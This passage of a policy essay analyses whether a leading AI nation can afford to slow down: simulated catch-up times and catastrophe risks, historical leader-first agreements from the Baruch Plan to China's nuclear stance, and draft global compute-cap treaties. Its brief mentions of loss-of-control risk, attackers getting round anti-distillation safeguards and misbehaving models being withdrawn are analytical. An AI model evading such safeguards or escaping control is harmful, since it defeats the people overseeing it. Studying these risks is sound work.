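If the leader in the table halves its speed to 8.3 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 37 points and stays there. But if the leader then had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. Slowing down uses up time the leader might want later, for instance if it discovered a dangerous fault in its models.

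In the main example, the leader can cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50 per cent to about 0.86 per cent and still stay ahead. If it cuts the share to 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because the follower is weak. If the follower's own research ran at a quarter of the leader's speed, the same formula would give a minimum of about 3 per cent, and if the two ran at the same speed, the minimum would be 50 per cent. A leader at the minimum has almost no time to respond to a surprise.

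### Rules that lower risk at home and raise it abroad

Gan also estimates how each policy changes the probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. At full speed, the leader's programme has a 75 per cent risk of such a catastrophe, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project. Three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in only about three months. Safety research reduces the danger at every later level, and Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

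Much depends on what happens when one country reaches the top of the scale. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger from both programmes then ends, perhaps because that country uses its AI to defend against the other. Alternatively, the follower continues, with its own risks, until it gets there too. The table gives the global probability of catastrophe if the follower races throughout.

| What the leader does | If the first arrival ends the danger | If the follower carries on |
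|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and puts the research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models to do AI research | 87% | 97% |

The bottom two rules reduce the risk from the leader's own programme, from 75 to 65 per cent under the ceiling and to 68 per cent under the older-models rule. But in the baseline, both raise the global risk. They slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, so the follower catches up when models are most dangerous, and the world then has two hazardous programmes. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole scale.

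The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite timing. It argues that extra time is most valuable late, when more capable AI can help with safety. Its ideal regime is a limit on risk. It concedes that a longer wait at lower capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distill the leader's models, and Gan's simulation gives good reason to take that exception seriously. But the simulation represents the limit on risk as little more than a slowdown with extra safety research. It leaves out other benefits the Project expects, such as companies withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design.

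Gan's warning also depends on the baseline assumption. If the follower carries on after the leader arrives, the ceiling leaves global risk at 99 per cent and the older-models rule lowers it slightly. Pausing alone then achieves little because the follower's programme remains dangerous. But if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, a 12-month pause would leave the risk at 47 per cent instead of 94. The leader could encourage this by giving away its safety research, which would be hard to portray as containment.

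### Measures that lengthen the lead

The leader could also hold back for longer if the follower were slower. Gan tests three ways to slow it. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan uses both to represent hardware restrictions. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of the leader's methods, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. In the baseline, the leader could then pause for up to 15 months, and the global risk would fall from 29 to 18 per cent.

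In practice, these measures are chip controls and action against distillation, which the Chinese papers cite as evidence of containment. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice and shows that the United States wants technological hegemony. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. But in Gan's equations, the follower's progress does limit the leader's caution. An American official could read the model as a safety case for chip controls, while a Chinese official could read it as proof that safety is the new argument for them.

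The gains in the model are a few months at most, and they don't account for the cost of the measures or any reaction by the follower. A government that lost access to foreign chips might spend more on making its own, which would raise the term that the controls were meant to reduce. It might also refuse to discuss a joint limit.

Guarding models against theft should provoke less resentment than some other ways of reducing diffusion, because it restricts nobody else's trade. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and users can still see a coding model's actions, such as editing files and running tests.

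American companies could also keep new models to themselves for longer. ChinaTalk argues that if they waited an extra six months before release, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. Release delays would first reduce the leader's own revenue. They would do less to answer the complaint of exclusion, since customers in every country would be waiting while the companies used the best models internally.

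### How large a lead is enough?

In May, four months before Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued for a much larger lead. It cites a forecast that Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories nevertheless stay within months of the frontier through the smuggling, remote access and distillation that Amodei later wanted stopped. If Washington closed those routes, it might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". China would then not match a model that an American company released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

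Anthropic's main reason is that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military advantage. It also argues on safety grounds that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. This last claim is doubtful, because in the KU Leuven model described earlier, cutting the laggard's chip supply did not stop it from sprinting when the leader paused.

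In Gan's simple formula, catch-up time is never shorter than the raw lead, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow a halt of at least that length. That roughly matches the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. But Anthropic's paper is about building the lead and sets no date for using it. It even rejects the word "race", because a race has a finish line and Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. The phrase "lock in" is also unfortunate, since Xin Qiang used the same words in September to describe what he thought the Americans were doing.

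Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, that the United States needed stricter export controls so that it would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead that would take, nobody had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Qian argues that the fear does not depend on the measured gap. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but opponents of regulation can always point to some other Chinese strength. One is electricity, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Another is talent, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still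 did in 2025. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate as early as 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He could say the same with a lead of 18 months, because the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

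Qian is right about the politics, but the lead a country needs depends on what it wants to do with it, so no single number fits every case. Laws that require companies to test their models and publish safety plans need very little lead. Astral Codex Ten puts their cost at 1 to 2 per cent of a training run. If a tenfold advantage in compute equals one to two years of lead, as the same essay estimates, 2 per cent equals three to six days. OpenAI's new monitoring, with its overhead of about 20 per cent, would use up one to two months of lead if it applied to everything. The United States has enough lead for either now. A complete halt for a year would use up all of the present lead even on the AI Futures Project's estimate, and probably more than all of it if China is as strong as the compute figures suggest.

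The Project argues that the United States need not decide in advance how long to hold back, because it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works only if Washington can tell how close China is. A single number for the lead may also leave out part of the answer. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country's models can do things the other's cannot. Someone who needs to run a capable model on their own computers, without the developer's permission, may already find China ahead.

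If Washington said publicly that it would slow down once it was 12 months ahead, Americans could at least hold it to that promise. But Beijing would see the same promise as an official statement that the United States intended to keep China a year behind, and would have little reason to help verify the slowdown.

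## What happened when earlier agreements asked the leading powers to act first?

In 1946 the United States had a longer lead in atomic weapons than it has in AI today, and it offered to give that lead up. The talks stalled over who would act first. Governments have faced the same question several times since, over ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases, nuclear tests and nuclear arsenals. The outcome usually depended on what the other countries had to do in return and how much the country that acted first had to sacrifice.

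### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet answer

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as negotiator, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), countries would first agree on a control system, put it into operation and set punishments for violators that no Security Council veto could block. The United States would wait until then to stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its full knowledge of how to build them.

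Other countries would therefore have moved first, opening their territory to inspectors and giving up any bomb projects of their own while the American stockpile still existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Washington would guarantee to eliminate the stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order in the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Every party would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Only one country had any, so this would have bound the leader first. A newspaper report of the speech, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that governments would have had six months to pass laws against violations. A committee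 would then have studied how to verify compliance.

Each side wanted the other to make its concession first. According to a 1972 study for the US House of Representatives, available from govinfo, the Americans would say little about timing. The United States would give up its bombs at the stage when the control system "would clearly signify to the world" that its safeguards protected everyone. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the United States would then keep its word, and got no date. Truman had written to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

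The Americans had military reasons for caution. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the committee that prepared the policy, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would have left the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the plan to set out its stages in detail, so that Americans could see where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The technical advisers thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, and they compromised on a vague section about stages. From it, Soviet leaders could tell that the American concession would come last, but not when.

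American officials also disagreed about how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. According to the govinfo study, Bush and the chemist James Conant expected it to take three or four years, while Groves thought 20 years more likely. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. Baruch thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted no veto over punishment.

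When Soviet delegates proposed destroying all nuclear bombs, an American replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside them, which could go into new ones. Both sides wanted to keep the fuel for peaceful uses. A ban on large training runs would likewise leave the chips in place, and whoever had the most chips would be best placed to start again.

Soviet leaders made a recognisable form of the containment objection to the Baruch Plan. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a device for maintaining the American monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. On 31 December the Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the United States no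 longer had a monopoly.

A better sequence of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his proposal. Stalin's cables with Molotov show that they added international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked it for saying nothing about control. That could have been a real concession or an attempt to repair a weak debating position. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, had already called Gromyko's original offer "thoroughly disingenuous". Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either. If he was right, both governments wanted the bomb, and the argument about who should go first gave them a respectable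 reason to refuse a deal.

### Ten years' grace and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a leader-first agreement that worked. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original text required industrial countries to act first. They had to freeze their consumption, then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 let a developing country take the same steps ten years later if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year.

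The grace period alone did not bring in China and India. Both governments objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that the substitutes would cost poor countries money. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London amendment also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. Rich and poor countries each held seven seats on the committee that ran the fund, so poor countries had a say in who got the money.

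The leaders then went faster than they had promised, ending nearly all production of CFCs for their own use by 1996. Developing countries followed by 2010, though compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples taken far from the source that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

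The Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because going first suited the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a government estimate from the 1980s that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. Even if no other country took part, the cuts would be worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans, largely by preventing skin cancer. DuPont, the biggest American producer of the restricted chemicals, could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty also banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members, so countries could not easily profit from others' restraint by staying out.

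### The Senate and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also required industrial countries to act first, this time in cutting greenhouse gases, but it set no date for developing countries to follow. In July 1997, before negotiations finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not sign a treaty limiting its emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled limits "within the same compliance period". President Clinton's government signed anyway but never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, and China, which it exempted from limits, soon became the largest emitter.

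The Senate's test, taken literally, would have ruled out the ozone treaty, which gave some other countries a ten-year delay. Yet the Senate had approved that treaty in 1988 by 83 votes to none. This suggests that senators could accept other countries acting later if the cost to the United States was low and the delay had a fixed end. Sunstein cites estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. If an American president wanted a treaty limiting frontier AI, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

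### A test ban that nobody joined

Mikhail Gorbachev tried going first without a treaty. In late July 1985, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He offered to continue the halt if the United States stopped too. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, but Gorbachev extended it several times, with the kind of persistence Osgood had recommended. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test that month.

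President Reagan's officials said that the Soviet Union could easily pause because it had just finished a series of tests. They argued that the United States still needed to test new weapons and check old ones, and that it could not verify a complete ban. Washington would therefore have had to give up tests it valued to respond as Gorbachev wanted, and it lost little by refusing. The Soviet offer was also easy to dismiss as publicity because missing a test did no immediate harm to Soviet security.

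The halt did bring some progress on verification. In the summer of 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, with Moscow's permission. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how scientists and doctors who worked across the Cold War divide pressed Gorbachev to stop testing and to keep the halt going. The House of Representatives voted that August to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, though it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit in October. For a leader in AI, the precedent is discouraging but not hopeless, because a year and a half of restraint won over part of Congress but none of the administration.

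### Two announcements in eight days

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its land-based short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to do the same, but most of the American steps did not depend on a reply. On 5 October, without a negotiated text, Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

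Bush was giving up weapons the United States no longer had much use for. Germany had united and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, so a nuclear shell with a range of a few dozen kilometres would have exploded among people the United States now wanted to protect. The country still had thousands of long-range warheads, so the announcement did not make it look weak.

Bush and Gorbachev also moved quickly because both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its warheads were scattered across several republics. Bush's officials put the American offer together within weeks of the coup attempt, as Susan Koch recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012). Washington wanted Moscow to gather up the small, portable weapons that a rebel unit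 could most easily seize, and Gorbachev had good reason to want the same.

The arrangement had no inspectors and no legal force. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and Russia still has many more tactical warheads than the United States. Bush's decision still proved sound because he had chosen steps that made sense even if the other side cheated.

### China's condition for joining nuclear limits

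China trails the leading nuclear powers and has been asking them to act first for more than 40 years. In 1982 its foreign minister, Huang Hua, told the United Nations that China would join in disarmament once the two superpowers had stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. The two arsenals have since shrunk by about four fifths, from more than 50,000 warheads in total to about 10,500, but China has not joined. Its officials can reply that neither rival ever stopped improving its weapons, but they have also replaced the demand for a cut of half with a less specific one. China's white paper of November 2025, quoted in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *the chinese white paper on arms control in the new era*, calls for "drastic and substantial reductions" by the countries with the largest arsenals, and for those cuts to be verifiable,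 irreversible and legally binding.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that any replacement must include China. Sputnik's *China Rejects US Nuclear Talks Demand as Unfair & Unfeasible* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded by calling the demand "unfair, irrational and impossible" at this stage. She repeated the refusal on 16 October, after President Trump said he was discussing denuclearisation with Moscow and Beijing. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports her saying that China's forces were not remotely on the same scale and that the United States had a special and primary responsibility to disarm.

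China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives estimates for January 2026 of about 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian. But China had about 500 two years earlier, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The demand that the leader cut first looks different to an American official while China is expanding its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says that Beijing has used the phrase about special responsibility to avoid serious talks.

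Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, wording that La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) traces to Jiang Zemin in 1999. According to the text in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders agreed only to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still insists on substantial American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits.

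Trump described the leading power's side of the problem on the flight home, telling Reuters that it was very hard for a president to say "we have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half" (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). Halving the arsenal would still leave the United States with twice the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects China to have by 2030, and China has never said that such a cut would be enough.

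China is more flexible about measures that don't affect the size of its arsenal. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Beijing voluntarily warned the United States and others before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The paper considers an agreement to give notice of launches one of the more realistic next steps. Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. The AI equivalents would be warnings about dangerous model behaviour and a hotline, and Beijing might accept both long before any cap.

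If Chinese negotiators applied their nuclear position to frontier AI, they would ask American companies to slow down substantially before discussing a limit on Chinese companies. A leader that agreed would want to know how much slowing was enough, but judging by the nuclear record, it would have little reason to expect an answer. A treaty with a trigger, such as the follower's best model matching the leader's, would at least specify this in advance.

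### What the successes had in common, and what carries over to AI

The ozone treaty and the 1991 withdrawals succeeded, and in both cases the leader stood to gain from its first step even if nobody followed. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training this summer without asking for anything in return, because they were worried about their own models. In Gan's simulation of a longer, national pause, a year spent on safety research greatly reduces the global risk if the danger ends once the leader reaches the top of the capability scale, but achieves little if the follower's programme stays dangerous after that.

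It helped Bush a great deal that the United States had more nuclear weapons than it needed. A country with thousands of long-range warheads can still deter an attack after giving up its nuclear artillery shells, whatever its rival has. The United States has many times China's compute, but its lead in AI is only months, and much of a frontier model's value comes from being better than the rival's. The United States could easily give up the few days that safety tests would take, but its lead is too short to absorb a year-long halt.

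Frontier AI mostly lacks cheap substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, and DuPont could sell the replacement. A developer under a limit could still sell older or narrower models, which can do plenty of commercial work, but no safer product does everything the best model does.

An AI agreement could also use payments, as the ozone agreement did, though on a different scale. The ozone fund started with $160 million for the whole developing world, while the law that Anthropic has proposed would cover companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Payments would do little to compensate China for stopping, but they could do more for countries with no frontier developer, especially if made as computing time or access to the best models. China would probably want chips, which the United States now withholds.

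Reversibility is the condition AI meets most easily, since a developer that pauses a training run keeps its chips and staff and can restart the run later. But reversibility does not seem to have decided any of these cases. Bush promised to destroy his artillery shells permanently, and Gorbachev matched him within eight days. The Soviet test halt was very easy to reverse, yet Washington ignored it for a year and a half.

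## What would an identical cap prohibit, and who would control it?

An identical cap binds every party from the same day, so it avoids the dispute over who goes first. The two main drafts set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, which would stop frontier development everywhere it now takes place. The drafts differ more over who may change the number, inspect a data centre or switch off its chips. The more detailed draft gives nearly all of those powers to the United States and China.

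### Miotti's treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes fourteen articles, based in part on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Each party would ban the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for existing models. OpenAI would so have had to withdraw GPT-4, which had been on sale for months. The terms are the same for every country, but the leader would have lost the most when the treaty took effect.

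Above a second threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they had safeguards such as outside audits and protection against theft. Parties would also ban human-level AI outright, however little compute it took.

The articles on control are much less detailed. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects to fall as training methods improve. The draft has no voting rule for those meetings. It commits the parties to negotiate an international agency, which would take over adjusting the cap and could lift it on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. The draft leaves open who would run the agency. In the meantime, parties would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The treaty would take effect once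 any two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

### One laboratory above the cap

Miotti had also helped design an institution that would be allowed to exceed the cap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Everyone else would stop at 10^24 FLOP, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would block larger runs. The laboratory would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that it could prove safe, and would attempt more capable ones only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific and medical discoveries.

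*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed a leader-first route to this arrangement. It urged the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps immediately, but neither government adopted one. Under the plan, the first country to act would draft a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the British AI safety summit of November 2023.

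An exemption for an international laboratory weakens the reasoning behind the cap. If nobody knows how to build AI safely above a certain size, it is dangerous for the laboratory to try too, and if the laboratory can do it safely, governments will ask why their own scientists cannot. A rule without exceptions is easier to explain and gives no country a precedent for arguing that its army or cancer researchers deserve the next exemption.

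Hausenloy and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that much of the danger comes from competition. Developers in a race favour the system that works best over the one they understand best, while a laboratory with no rivals could stop for as long as it needed. This is a good reply if haste is the main problem, but not if the problem is ignorance, since a patient laboratory could still misjudge what it had built.

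The exemption also creates two classes of member. For security, Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would choose staff by expertise, security checks and conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as possible. They would also vet findings before sharing them, even with signatory states, because a method that makes a small model more capable might also work on a large one. Most members would therefore be bound by the cap while a selected group learned about systems above it. If few of that group were Chinese, the complaint about exclusion would be stronger than it is now, when China at least has its own laboratories.

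### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The fullest proposed text for an identical cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) seek to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

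Scher and colleagues also set the cap on new training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Models from before the agreement may stay in use, but any further training of them ("post-training" in the draft) must stop at 10^23 FLOP. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above the main cap. Because many of these are open-weight, the researchers see no practical way to stop people from using them, but they think inspectors could prevent large modifications. The leader would give up much less under this agreement than under Miotti's treaty, because American companies could go on selling the models they already have.

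Developers must report training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. Before such a run, the developer gives officials its training code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to its data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must agree in writing before training starts. Smaller runs need no permission.

To enforce these limits, the parties would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared buildings that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would also watch the factories and follow each new chip to a declared site. Governments can find the largest data centres fairly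 easily from satellite images and electricity records. Small clusters are much harder to find, so governments would depend on sales records, informers and police work.

The agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to about an eightieth after four years, so a run near the reporting threshold could produce what a run at the cap produces now. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered computers, and advances in AI chips. A technical body would decide which work to forbid and which only to monitor. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing forbidden work. Research on particular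 uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

The limits on chip research would affect countries differently. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. A freeze on better designs and manufacturing methods would cost both companies future sales but preserve their lead. A Chinese chipmaker trying to reproduce what TSMC can already do might have to persuade the technical body that its work was not an advance.

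### States that refuse, and states that leave

A country that stayed out would lose its supply of AI chips and the machines that make them, because member countries would refuse such sales by default, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". That country could still rent chips located in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too.

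If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could go further. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, the agreement authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber-sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Members that broke the rules would face the same treatment, as would former members. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

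Scher and colleagues argue that one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everybody, so an agreement that tolerated outsiders would fail. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They also prefer to write the threat of force into the agreement, which makes the threat more credible and lets the agreement limit how force is used, for example by banning the annexation of territory.

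This reasoning is consistent, but it means a trailing state might accept the cap only under threat. The ozone treaty also barred trade with outsiders, but it did not authorise attacks on their factories. A government that signed to avoid losing its chips, and possibly its data centres, would have good reason to look for a way out once it could make its own chips. Countries would also have the same right to strike, but few could use it against a distant data centre, and none could safely use it against the United States or China.

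China would be in a better position than most trailing states. The agreement presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, so it would remove the international objection to selling China the chips that Washington now withholds, though it would not oblige Washington to permit the sales. Sales of chip-making machines have no such presumption and would need the consent of both the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of the machines to China even after China had signed.

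### A limit that depends on an audit

A third draft has no fixed cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require rigorous oversight of developers that train models above a set level of compute. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A developer that passed the audits could continue, however large its model.

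This would be easier for a leader to accept than a ban, because the leader would give up little unless something is wrong. Like Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, it would tend to restrict the leader first, but one developer's failure would not automatically stop the others.

It is difficult to decide what counts as too much risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test of dangerous knowledge suggests a model is harmless, but passing one does not prove it is dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

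With tests this uncertain, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, they will seldom be able to stop anyone. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. For the most capable models, that might amount to a ban, because nobody yet knows what adequate evidence would look like. A treaty with one threshold for everyone could therefore restrict almost nothing or be nearly as strict as Miotti's, depending on how it assigns the burden of proof.

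Who controls the institutes would matter just as much. Scholefield and colleagues list existing institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. If that network had the power to pause a Chinese model, Beijing would see American allies deciding whether its companies could continue. Adding a Chinese institute would help, but the network would still need a rule for when the Chinese and American auditors disagreed.

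### How low is 10^24 FLOP?

The table compares the thresholds with published estimates for known models. The times are for a data centre with 100,000 H100s and use Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format. That speed is about 2.5 times the one assumed for the training runs described earlier.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model | Time on 100,000 H100s |
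|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Regulation begins in Miotti's treaty | 10 seconds |
| 10^22 | Reporting and approval begin in the 2025 agreement | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models in the 2025 agreement | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Cap in both drafts | Under 3 hours |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model | 8 hours |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model | 14 hours |
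| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 2 days |
| 10^26 | Reporting began here under President Biden's order of 2023 | 12 days |

Today's largest runs are probably far bigger than any in the table. If they have grown at the rate Belfield thought possible, they now use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,000 times the cap. Other drafts allow larger runs. One by Tolga Bilge, described by Scholefield and colleagues, reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans all development only from 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just above GPT-4's training compute.

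Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be irreversible. The agreement would still permit useful new models, though none near the present frontier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a developer could match GPT-4 within the cap a little under three years after its release, or around the end of 2025.

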